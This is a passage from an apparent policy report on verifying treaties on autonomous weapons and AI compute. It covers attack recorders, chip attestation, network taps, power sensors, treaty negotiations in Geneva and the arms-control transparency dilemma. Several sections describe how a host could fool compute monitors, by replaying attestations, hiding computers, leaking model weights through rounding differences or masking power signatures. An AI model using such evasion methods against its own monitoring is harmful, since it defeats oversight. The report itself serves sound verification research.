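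A host could also program an autonomous weapon to wait a few seconds so that a human appears to be controlling it. The weapon would then lose some of its speed, which Altmann regards as probably the strongest military reason for autonomy. The possibility of detection would therefore limit the advantage of cheating even if the host were never caught.

A large swarm suggests autonomy because there may not be enough people to control it, but drones on preset routes can look much the same. Arms control advocates have shown little concern about such routes, which automate only navigation. To tell the two apart, observers would have to look for adaptation, such as regrouping after losses or following a moving vehicle. Even then, a person may have chosen each drone's target before launch and left only the steering to software.

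Kallenborn also points out that intelligence services may intercept orders to use autonomous weapons, and that such weapons have to appear somewhere in an army's training and doctrine. Intelligence agencies are often reluctant to say how they know something, so this evidence may convince one government but not others. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective whistleblowers would be, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

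### Drones built by the million

All these checks are harder to apply to the cheap drones that Russia and Ukraine use. If a country launched a million a year, and jamming, faults and careless paperwork left only 1 per cent of those flights without a usable record, inspectors would have 10,000 gaps to explain each year. Several hundred prohibited attacks could easily be among them. Inspectors also could not establish how many drones exist where small workshops assemble them from commercial parts.

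Complete records are a more realistic goal for large drones that return to base. A missing record would stand out because a state may own only a few hundred of these drones, they need airfields that satellites can watch, and they fire missiles that inspectors can count.

For cheap drones, a treaty could require the recorder to be in the control station, as in Altmann's variant for self-destroying weapons. Inspectors would then have far fewer recorders to check. But a fully autonomous drone does not need a control station during its attack, so the weapons the treaty prohibits would be the most likely to leave no record.

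## Attestation of software and computing

If a drone can attack without leaving a record, a monitor needs another way to find out what its software permits. Attestation, a signed statement by trusted hardware about which software a machine is running, could provide one. A log records what a machine did, such as firing a missile at 14:02, and an inspection shows only what inspectors found on the day they came. With attestation, a monitor can check which software the machine is running at the time of the request, and can check again the next day without sending anyone.

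### From a secret key to a signed reply

The manufacturer stores a secret key in a protected part of the chip. The chip can sign data with the key but should never release it. The manufacturer also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

Each time the machine starts, a short program fixed in the chip hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on until the control software is running. The chip combines the hashes in order into a single code, much as a hash chain does, so changing any program changes the code. Engineers call this process measurement. A modified program cannot hide its presence, because an earlier program measured it before it ran.

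The monitor then sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before. Suppose the number is 58213 and the code for the drone's software begins with b41d. The chip signs the two together and sends them back. The monitor checks the signature, checks that the reply contains 58213, and looks for b41d on a list of approved codes. Without the challenge, a host could save one reply from a day when the approved software was installed and send it again every time the monitor asked.

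A related feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only system software that an authorised party has approved. The chip's vendor usually gives this approval, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the power to a monitor. That might be acceptable in a data centre, but armed forces are unlikely to let a rival decide whether their drones start. A treaty on weapons would therefore probably have to settle for attestation, which reports unapproved software without blocking it.

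If someone exploits a flaw in a program that is already running, the program may also behave differently while the code recorded at start-up stays the same. Legitimate updates do change the code, so somebody must examine each new code and add it to the approved list.

### What a matching hash proves about a drone

In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt applied several of these ideas to weapons. A drone would have verification zones, which inspectors may examine, and quarantine zones, which stay closed and which inspectors must assume contain AI. The system that releases the drone's weapons would be a verification zone, while fuel management could be a quarantine zone. Inspectors would trace where the command to release a weapon can come from. If it can come from a quarantine zone, they cannot rule out that an AI gives it.

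Engineers could keep the zones apart by leaving out any wire between them or by putting a small checkpoint program at the boundary. The checkpoint could accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but reject an order to fire. Unlike the rest of the software, it would be short enough for an inspector to read. Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide this way, so states would have to introduce the design gradually in new weapons.

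The report treats its search for AI chips as only a first check, because an ordinary processor may be fast enough to run AI on a small drone.

To detect changes after the visit, Mittelsteadt suggests a "hashing device" that would occasionally hash the weapon's code and broadcast the result to an observer. The proposal is close to attestation, but the report does not mention a protected key or a fresh challenge. Without them, the host could broadcast the approved hash from any transmitter, whatever code the weapon was running.

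The report also proposes a radiation sensor that would first learn the emission patterns the approved software produces as it runs, then raise an alarm at any unfamiliar one. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by the US military in which a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But a circuit's emissions change as it ages. Power lines also interfere with the measurement, as do radar jammers, which military drones are likely to encounter often.

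Even a perfect attestation shows only that the approved program is present. As with inspection equipment, somebody must first establish that the program behaves as the treaty requires. With a large neural network, nobody can do this by reading the code, because the behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned in training. A simple checkpoint outside the network should therefore enforce the requirement for a human command. The hash must also cover the weapon's settings, since changing one might switch off the requirement.

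A matching hash also does not rule out a second computer. The approved software may wait for a command from the operator's console, and a computer hidden in the drone or plugged into the console could supply that command while every hash still matched. The host could also pass the monitor's challenge to a compliant drone in a hangar and send back that drone's reply. Inspectors would have to examine the wiring and record which key belongs to which aircraft, then seal the chip in place.

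Timing may reveal some of these tricks. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a test that needs no protected key. The monitor fills all of a machine's memory with random data, then requests random pieces of it. If the host has kept some memory free for a hidden program, the machine must fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere. Reading its own memory takes at most about 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a monitor can measure this difference over a data centre's network. The test would also miss a second computer that needed nothing from the first.

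For weapons, attestation may be more useful for the recorder than for the drone's control software. The recorder in the Gubrud–Altmann scheme, called a glass box, runs published software that would rarely need an update, so the list of approved codes would be short. If each attack record included a signed statement identifying the recorder's software, inspectors would have evidence about the months between visits, when the host holds the box. The statement would not show whether the drone can attack autonomously, but the scheme does not require that.

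### Logging and re-running AI work

Most recent research on attestation for treaties concerns data centres, where a few thousand chips in one building may be enough to break an agreement. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking declared computing work and detecting undeclared work, and divide each task in two. For declared work, the monitor must find out whether the host did what it declared and whether that work followed the rules. For undeclared work, the monitor must look both on known machines and in hidden data centres.

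In the first proposed layer of verification, AI chips would keep the log. A chip would sign a certificate for each job, stating, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. Developers have already released a limited version of this system. If secure boot forced every chip to run the software that issues certificates, the host could not leave a job out of the log. This would solve the completeness problem for the chips covered, which attack records cannot do for drones without recorders.

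Devices outside the chips can also produce the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design in which devices on the data centre's cables hash the traffic and send the monitor only the hashes. In Cankaya's fuller system, the host also writes a manifest that links the hashes to jobs, for instance by listing which hashes belong to the answer to a particular prompt.

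Later, the monitor chooses some of the hashes at random. The host loads the original data into a small, isolated set of computers inside its own data centre. These computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the declared job from the same inputs, and compare the result with the logged output. The machine that does the heavy calculation never receives the host's claimed output, so it cannot copy it.

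Checking a small sample of a host's jobs can be enough to detect cheating. If a fraction *p* of the jobs are false, *n* random checks find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When one job in 1,000 is false, 3,000 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding one, whether the host ran a million jobs or a billion. But if a host hides 100 false jobs among ten million, 3,000 checks have only a 3 per cent chance. As with rigged glass boxes, sampling may miss rare cheating, so it is better at detecting the training of a large model than a few prohibited uses of a permitted one.

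Re-running a job may not give exactly the same answer. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The order in which an AI chip adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is handling at once.

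If the monitor tolerates small differences, the host can hide data in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates the leak at about 0.1 bits per token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. A data centre with 200,000 chips, all at full capacity, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The host can prevent this by logging its software versions and the number of requests in each batch, so that the monitor can repeat the host's additions in the same order. Cankaya has reproduced the results of one small language model exactly.

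Repeating the whole training of a large model would be impractical for a monitor. A method called proof of learning lets the monitor check part of the training instead. The host saves copies of the model at intervals, known as checkpoints, along with the data it used between them. The monitor picks an interval, starts from the earlier checkpoint and tests whether training on the stated data leads to the later one. Baker and colleagues point out that a host may be able to fabricate checkpoints that pass this test without having done the training.

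Proof of training data adds evidence that the model learned from the listed data. The host commits to the data and their order in advance, so it cannot choose them afterwards to fit the result. A model usually does better for a while on examples it has just seen, and the monitor can check for this improvement. It will be missing if the host lists examples that it never used. Such evidence would matter for a ban on training with dangerous biological data, because the amount of computation would look the same with or without those data. But if the host used prohibited data in only one interval out of 1,000, a monitor who re-ran 20 intervals would have a 2 per cent chance of including that one.

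### Tests in 2026

A monitor can measure the electricity a chip uses without querying the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector was built using only examples of permitted activity, which meant answering prompts or sitting idle. It caught all 188 episodes of model training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

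This improves on detectors that learn from examples of prohibited work. Kimpson summarises two earlier tests, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, in which such detectors were 97 and 98 per cent accurate. When the operator used a disguise that was not among the examples, detection fell to as little as 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's test.

Kimpson's method is vulnerable because the monitor has to record permitted work on the host's machines. If the host secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector will treat training as permitted work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the about 28 minutes of recording used to set the alarm threshold made one hidden run undetectable. The detector still raised no false alarms, so the monitor would have had no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment also used one chip and a small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt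 to the detector.

Power readings are less useful for measuring how much work a chip did. Suppose a declared job could legitimately use anywhere from 80 to 120 units of energy. A host that completes it with 80 can use the other 40 for hidden work, and the meter will still show a plausible total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this margin on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chips' capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because capacity refers to the declared type of calculation, and hidden work may use a faster one. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid work equal to at least 41 per cent of capacity.

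The margin fell to 5.9 per cent under the strictest conditions, when the monitor could also re-run the declared work at a known chip setting. This result supports combining methods, although it assumes that the host did the declared work, which a power meter cannot confirm.

Monitoring a whole building's power draw is less intrusive than fitting a probe to every chip. Training repeats the same steps, which gives a data centre's power draw a regular rhythm. But *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) points out that equipment that suppresses a narrow band of frequencies in the power draw could remove this rhythm without changing anything else.

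Attestation has advanced less than these sensors. In a pilot with the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests using existing secure chips, but Kimpson and colleagues write that monitoring software with the tamper resistance and attestation a treaty would need does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility study from April, lists attestation of AI work and proof of training among the methods that still need research and development. The network device exists as a software simulation that handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Its designers expect a hardware demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

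### Readiness, cost and trust

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others. The three technical layers are security features in the AI chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could start using these last three fairly quickly, but a host could probably evade the technical layers until much more research has been done on them.

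Chip features would give the monitor the most detailed view of what the chips did, but may be the most expensive option. Makers cannot usually repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture. NVIDIA shipped roughly four million chips to data centres in 2023, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put more weight on physical access. They found that most technical methods needed years of research, and argued that inspectors could often do the same job. To locate AI chips, for example, inspectors could immediately start counting them and installing cameras. Alternatively, each chip could attest to its location by replying to servers in known places, since a distant chip cannot reply as quickly as a near one. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret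 key could send the replies from somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart also favour a limit on connections. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry text answers, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. To verify the limit, the monitor would need to check the cables but would not need to inspect the code.

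Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees use a separate processor that monitors an AI chip and could enforce rules on it. An enclosure protects both from tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The April 2026 study still classed such guarantees as needing research and development. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, supports them partly because zero-knowledge proofs, the main software-only alternative, still require far too much computation for AI.

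| Method | Readiness | Main cost | What the monitor must rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | On sale, but probably too weak against a state | Possible replacement of millions of chips | The chip's designer, manufacturer and keys |
| **Network taps** | Designs and a simulation | Taps, storage and computers for re-running jobs | Its own taps, and proof that no other link exists |
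| **Power sensors** | Tests on individual chips | Sensors and computers for re-running jobs | Its own sensors and an honest reference recording |
| **Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees** | Research and development | An extra processor and enclosure for the chips | A design and factory that both sides have checked |
| **Inspections and cameras** | Usable at once | Access to data centres | Inspectors who can see every site |
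| **Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence** | Usable with little preparation | Protection for sources | People who know about a violation and reveal it |

Cankaya's design target is for the added equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has yet built a full system that could show whether this is achievable.

### Who made the chip and who holds its keys

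An attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. If the host's government can order the manufacturer to certify an extra key, an ordinary computer holding that key can sign a false statement about its software, and the signature will pass every check. China would therefore have good reason to doubt an American chip's report on an American data centre, and the United States would doubt a Chinese chip in a Chinese drone. The owner of a chip can also attack it physically, as researchers have repeatedly done to defeat commercial secure hardware.

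Taking a chip apart may not prove that it is free of sabotage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* cites a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a highly capable adversary has not sabotaged a chip during design or manufacture. Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on building advanced processors that two rival states can both trust. After three decades of trying, specialists in nuclear verification have achieved such mutual trust only with extremely simple circuits.

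Tamper-evident enclosures are one response. If somebody opens the case, a seal breaks or a sensor records the intrusion, and inspectors find out at their next visit. This protects a chip from later interference, but not from a hidden flaw it had when it left the factory. Cankaya also doubts that seals alone would stop a capable state, and wants cameras, sensors or guards wherever the equipment operates. A data centre can have all of these, but a drone cannot, and an enemy who captures one may have years to study its recorder.

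Rival states could also build the device together. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that each side justify every design choice to the others, which would make it harder to hide a deliberate weakness. Representatives of each bloc would watch production, and an independent body would test the chips. Dismantling a sample may miss a few sabotaged devices, so the devices should also go to customers at random. A host then could not be sure of receiving the sabotaged ones.

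If the two sides cannot agree on one processor design, each could supply its own processor. Both processors would receive the same data, and the device would accept a result only if their outputs matched. Each side could then trust the result without trusting the other's processor. *International Security Applications* suggests that doubling the overhead in this way, for example from 5 to 10 per cent, need not make the device too expensive.

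Cankaya's system uses the same principle and requires both sides to trust only simple parts. An optical splitter made of fused glass strands sends identical copies of a signal to both parties, and an inspector can check the splitter with a microscope. The monitor's own equipment calculates the hashes, and the host recalculates them to check its copy. The host could do the same with a weapon recorder.

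Two processors in a weapon, one supplied by a rival, could keep separate records for inspectors to compare. The weapon should not need both processors to agree before it can fire, because the rival could then disable it by making its own processor fail. Even with separate records, every drone would carry a device from a possible enemy, and the countries with armed drones would have to agree on whose processors to use.

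The third response is to use several independent layers. If two methods each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, together they have a 75 per cent chance, as long as their failures are unrelated. A host could practise on copies of the equipment in secret, but it would still have to defeat every layer each time it cheated. However, taps, sensors and enclosures all depend on guards and inspectors to keep the host from rewiring the building, so a single lapse could disable them together. The layers also have to cover the same violation, because three excellent ways to monitor a known data centre do not improve the chance of finding a hidden one.

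Recorders must also withstand stronger attacks as AI systems become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. A host may soon need only computing time for attacks that once took a team of specialists, and Cankaya's threat model already assumes that states attack with AI's help. This favours very small devices, because engineers can try to prove mathematically that they work as specified. One experimental guard, which checks a processor's results before releasing them, took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, which is short enough to attempt such a proof.

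States could use the same AI tools to search a recorder's design for flaws before they agree to it, but they would still find some after the recorders were in service. Correcting the software would change its hash, so both sides would have to examine and approve the new version before the old one became too dangerous to keep. If they were slow to agree, inspectors would have to choose between trusting a recorder with a known flaw and accepting one whose software nobody had approved.

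## What a record can show about human control

Even if every recorder worked, nobody had tampered with the data, and each attack had a record, inspectors would still have to decide whether the records showed human control. Gubrud and Altmann's rule requires a human decision for each attack. Compliance depends on four separate facts: a command was sent, a person sent it, that person had adequate information, and they exercised judgement.

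### From the command to the decision

The proposed records give strong evidence of the command and much weaker evidence of the judgement behind it.

| What has to be true | Evidence in the record | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| **A command was sent** | Console log and the identifier in both glass boxes | Little, if the record is genuine |
| **A person sent it** | Camera view of the hands, physical key | Who was holding the key, and whether the host staged the scene |
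| **The person had adequate information** | Video and data on the operator's screen | Whether the data were right, and what the person had learned elsewhere |
| **The person exercised judgement** | Time taken, and actions such as zooming in or waiting | What the person was thinking |

A recording of the screen shows what the operator could have seen. It leaves out information from elsewhere, such as a morning briefing or a radio call from troops near the target, so an attack that looks reckless in the recording may have been well founded. Auditors can ask the host for the missing material, but the host did not commit to it at the time and so could write it afterwards.

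No instrument records judgement, so auditors have to infer it from behaviour. If an operator zooms in, waits for a pedestrian to leave the street and then fires, the record is good evidence of a decision. If the operator fires at once, auditors can't tell whether they recognised a tank immediately or didn't look. The 2013 paper's requirement of two unmistakable actions does not remove this doubt, because a person can press two buttons without thinking.

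### Approving a machine's suggestions

The doubt is greatest when a computer proposes the targets. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes Lavender, an Israeli system that generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in Gaza. Operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each one before authorising a strike, and about 10 per cent of the suggestions were reportedly wrong. These figures come from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers whom the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed in 2024. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying it used a database to cross-check intelligence, not a system that identifies militants.

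If the officers' account is accurate, a camera would have shown a person approving every target. Twenty seconds is about as long as the operator took in Monday's hypothetical attack, which passed every check. According to Abraham's sources, officers used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man. A careful assessment and one that checked almost nothing could therefore produce recordings of the same length.

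The approvals also happened away from the aircraft and before the attack. A record that starts when a pilot or drone operator selects the target would cover only the last step. To document the decision that mattered most, the host would have to start recording when an analyst accepts the computer's suggestion.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. Those participants missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. The participants were students, not soldiers, but the result shows why auditors cannot assume that operators used the information on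 their screens.

In a well-documented case from March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery classified a returning British Tornado as a hostile missile, and its crew shot the aircraft down, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. A recorder would have shown that a human crew had a minute to think and gave the command to fire. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to be able to judge an attack without relying on the machine's own assessment, but this crew could hardly have done so in the time available.

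Records of many decisions can help show whether an operator is checking a system's suggestions carefully, which is harder to tell from a single record. Suppose a system is wrong about one target in ten, and a careful operator catches half of the errors. That operator should reject about five suggestions in a hundred. The chance of rejecting none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, so an operator who approved all hundred was probably not checking that carefully.

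Auditors could make this calculation only if the host also logged rejected suggestions, but the Gubrud–Altmann scheme records only attacks. They would need a reasonably accurate estimate of the system's error rate too. A host that knew about the test could try to pass it by telling its operators to reject a few suggestions at random. Inspectors might get better evidence by adding false targets to an exercise and counting how many the operators caught, although people tend to take more care when they know inspectors are watching.

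### One command for a swarm

Suppose an operator presses a button once and 20 drones destroy 20 vehicles. Every drone holds an identifier from the same console, and every attack comes after the command, so the times raise no suspicion. Whether a person selected the targets depends on what happened before the operator pressed the button. Marking each vehicle separately would leave 20 entries in the log and, at three seconds each, take a minute. Drawing a line around a column of vehicles would leave one entry, and so would telling the swarm to destroy any tank it found.

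Diplomats in Geneva had to distinguish between those last two cases when they defined a lethal autonomous weapon. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, set out the agreed understanding on the last day, according to a United Nations transcript. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified. The column fits this reading because a person chose it. If the system decides which objects to attack within a category, as the swarm did with the tanks, the weapon still falls under the definition of autonomous.

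To apply that distinction, an auditor would need to see what the operator marked, on which image, and where each drone then went, as well as the command and its time. The delay between the marking and the strike also matters because the column can change in between. If the operator marked the column, an ambulance joined it two minutes later, and a drone hit the ambulance, the record should show that no person had chosen that vehicle.

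### Drones that finish the attack themselves

Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator shortly before impact. Some drones in Ukraine can reportedly lock on to a target the operator has picked and keep following it after the link fails. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target flies for another 18 seconds, during which the operator's console receives no data.

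If the drone hits the vehicle that the operator selected, most people would probably say that a person decided on the attack. But the drone may have switched to a different vehicle, or soldiers beside the target may have raised their hands in surrender when nobody could call the drone off. The console's record looks the same in all three cases. While the link still worked, the drone could reduce the uncertainty by sending an image of the object it had locked on to. Video from another drone might then show what it hit.

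A treaty would have to decide whether a command still counts as human control once the operator can no longer cancel it, because even a perfect recording could not settle that question. The treaty could require every drone to abort or destroy itself when the link fails. Auditors could check that rule fairly easily, since any attack after the loss of the link would be a violation. Armed forces would be reluctant to accept the rule, because an enemy could then defeat every drone by jamming its link.

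### Human decisions based on old data

In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The director of the Central Intelligence Agency told Congress that planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and that American databases still placed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. China did not accept the explanation. If the explanation is true, a full record would have shown people selecting a target and ordering an attack, as a rule on human control requires. The rule would not have prevented the mistake, and an audit of human control alone would have found no violation.

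To test whether information was adequate, auditors would need the source and date of each important item. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and has returned to civilian use before the strike. A record could show that somebody last confirmed the target's use six hours before the strike. Whether six hours was too long is a legal judgement that depends on how quickly the target's use could change and whether anyone had the means to check again.

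### What the Geneva texts ask for

Gubrud and Altmann's rule requires a command for each attack, so they could design their record around that command. The texts under discussion in Geneva do not require a command for each attack. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts tried to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether people could sometimes exercise control before the system selected a target, instead of during the attack.

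The group in effect answered yes in its draft of December 2025. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways states should ensure it, including a responsible chain of command and limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Under the draft, a weapon counts as autonomous even if a person sets the parameters of its targets. But the draft prohibits only systems and uses that do not meet the requirements of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. A launch without a preceding command could therefore be legal, and Tuesday's unexplained launch in the invented example would no longer be evidence of a violation.

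The December draft also required states to have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might have broken the law. A state could meet this requirement by keeping excellent attack records for its own investigators, even if it never showed them to another government. The draft asked states to prevent and mitigate automation bias as much as possible, but it didn't name any measure that an outsider could check.

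The December text left out traceability. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked for it to be put back, and the July draft did so. The ICRC's paper describes a paragraph requiring the weapons to work in a predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable way. Such a paragraph would have given every party a reason to build the recorders that an audit depends on, though it would not have let one state audit another.

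At the start of the final session, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve the provisions on traceable weapons. On 3 September, the chair circulated a revision that kept a paragraph with terms some delegations did not regard as agreed legal language. According to a United Nations transcript, he told those delegations that many others attached great importance to the paragraph. The experts adopted their report by consensus early on 5 September. Human Rights Watch reports that the references to traceability, the three related qualities, ethical considerations, and the design and development of weapons had been removed by then. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

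The adopted report also reversed the order of the key phrase to "control and human judgment". Israel had supported the change because it thought the older order suggested continuous human control over the weapon. Italy's delegate described this control as exercised "directly or indirectly" at a meeting the following week, according to the automatic transcript in United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and it still contains some practical measures. However, Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human control in practice, and France listed limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters among the missing elements.

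### Who would accept which rule

Not all supporters of a treaty want a human command before each attack. At a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the ICRC said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The ICRC wants binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons aimed at people and restrict others to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

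Several armed forces would resist anything closer to the Gubrud–Altmann rule. Singapore's delegate pointed out that an air defence system may face threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully. Canada held that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack. Israel listed system design, operating parameters and mission planning among the ways to exercise judgement. In all these cases, much of the evidence of human control would date from long before the weapon fired.

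According to the Lieber Institute article, the United States rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argues that how much human involvement is necessary depends on the weapon and the mission, and that existing law already covers the decisions that matter. Good faith is a state of mind, so a camera at a console could hardly confirm or refute it. By September, the United States had accepted "control and human judgment" in the report and was praising the result. It also suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they apply the law, as a confidence-building measure.

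Russia agrees that human control is important but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. If every state wrote its own test, an auditor could check only whether a state had followed its own policy. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and does not require constant direct control. It also opposed using the experts' work as a step towards a binding treaty, and ruled out any duty to share source code or training data. The Gubrud–Altmann scheme could address Türkiye's objection to sharing code, since inspectors would not read the weapon's software.

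More states sought a treaty than opposed one. By September, 76 supported opening negotiations, and by the review conference in November, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. According to Jurist, a bloc of Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Because decisions required consensus, opponents could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the United States and Russia were among those that did.

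On 21 November, the conference instead gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. The parties will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted. A voluntary framework could still encourage states to keep records, but a state that refused to open them would not be breaking an obligation. The September report left out traceability, but the experts are free to put it back.

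### Records for a looser rule

If the eventual rule lets a weapon choose its targets within limits that people set, auditors can compare the limits with what the weapon did. Suppose an officer orders an armed drone to search an area for tanks. The host deposits a hash of the order before the drone takes off, and the drone logs its position, the time and each shot. The figures in the table are invented.

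| Limit | Order deposited before the flight | Drone's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Area** | A rectangle of 4 by 5 km | All three shots inside it | Kept |
| **Duration** | 10:00 to 12:00 | Shots at 10:41, 11:26 and 12:07 | Broken by seven minutes |
| **Engagements** | No more than three | Three | Kept |
| **Target type** | Tanks | Software labelled all three targets as tanks | Open without images |

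Depositing the order early prevents the host from writing a more permissive one after the flight. The sealed mission plans in *Law at the Speed of AI* would serve a similar purpose. The drone needs no link to its operator when it fires, so the method can cover long flights and jammed areas that the original scheme cannot. It could also cover air defence guns if the order specified when they were allowed to switch to automatic fire.

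Area, duration and the number of engagements suit this kind of audit because a system can log them as numbers. The auditors still have to trust the recorder's clock and position data. A drone that explodes on its target must transmit its log before impact, which jamming may prevent.

Target type is much harder to verify. The log shows how the software classified an object, but not whether the classification was correct. Auditors could usually recognise a tank in images from the drone's camera, but they could not tell from a picture of a bus whether it was carrying soldiers. The ICRC's proposal to limit targets to those that are military by nature, which the July draft had dropped, would therefore make records more useful as well as reducing the risk to civilians.

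The drafts also called for people to be able to deactivate a weapon. An attack record contains evidence of that ability only if somebody tried to use it. Inspectors could ask for a demonstration, but the host could install different software the next day.

A more serious weakness is that somebody has to set the limits. An order allowing a drone to attack any military vehicle anywhere in a country for 30 days would produce records with no violations. The ICRC noted that the September draft set no maximum area or time, and Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" might make safeguards optional. The experts would have to agree on maximums, perhaps different for a city and the open sea, before a rival government could learn much from such an audit. Even then, an officer might sign the widest permitted order every morning without reading it. One signed order would not reveal this,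 but a year of identical orders would give auditors good reason to suspect it.

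## Checking records without exposing military secrets

To judge whether a person controlled an attack, auditors may need to see the operator's video, the orders and the source of the information about the target. The same material can show an enemy how well a drone's camera works, how quickly its operators react and where the audited state gets its intelligence. A state may therefore refuse an audit even if it has followed every rule.

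### Why monitoring can prevent an agreement

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals that agreed on limits could save some of this money without weakening their relative positions. A state can remove its rivals' fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like. That fear is a common explanation for the lack of agreements, but it doesn't explain why states rarely allow such inspections.

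In Coe and Vaynman's account, a deal needs enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. But monitoring often reveals other information too, such as how best to attack a base, and the monitor cannot credibly promise not to use it. Monitoring therefore also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitor would gain more by attacking or building up its forces than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the monitored side can safely allow, no deal is possible.

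This example uses invented numbers and a version of their model without the discount on future gains. Suppose a secret weapons programme costs the host 1 unit and has a 20 per cent chance of success, and that success would leave the host 40 units better off than if the deal had collapsed. The programme is then worth 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7 units on average. To deter cheating, the other state offers concessions worth 10 units, which the host loses if the weapon appears or if inspectors find the unfinished programme. If inspectors find it with probability *p*, cheating would lose the host 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*) units on average. That loss equals the programme's 7-unit value when *p* is 62.5 per cent. If the host can safely allow only inspections that would find half of such programmes, the two sides cannot agree.

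The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, and the inspections would never need to be perfect.

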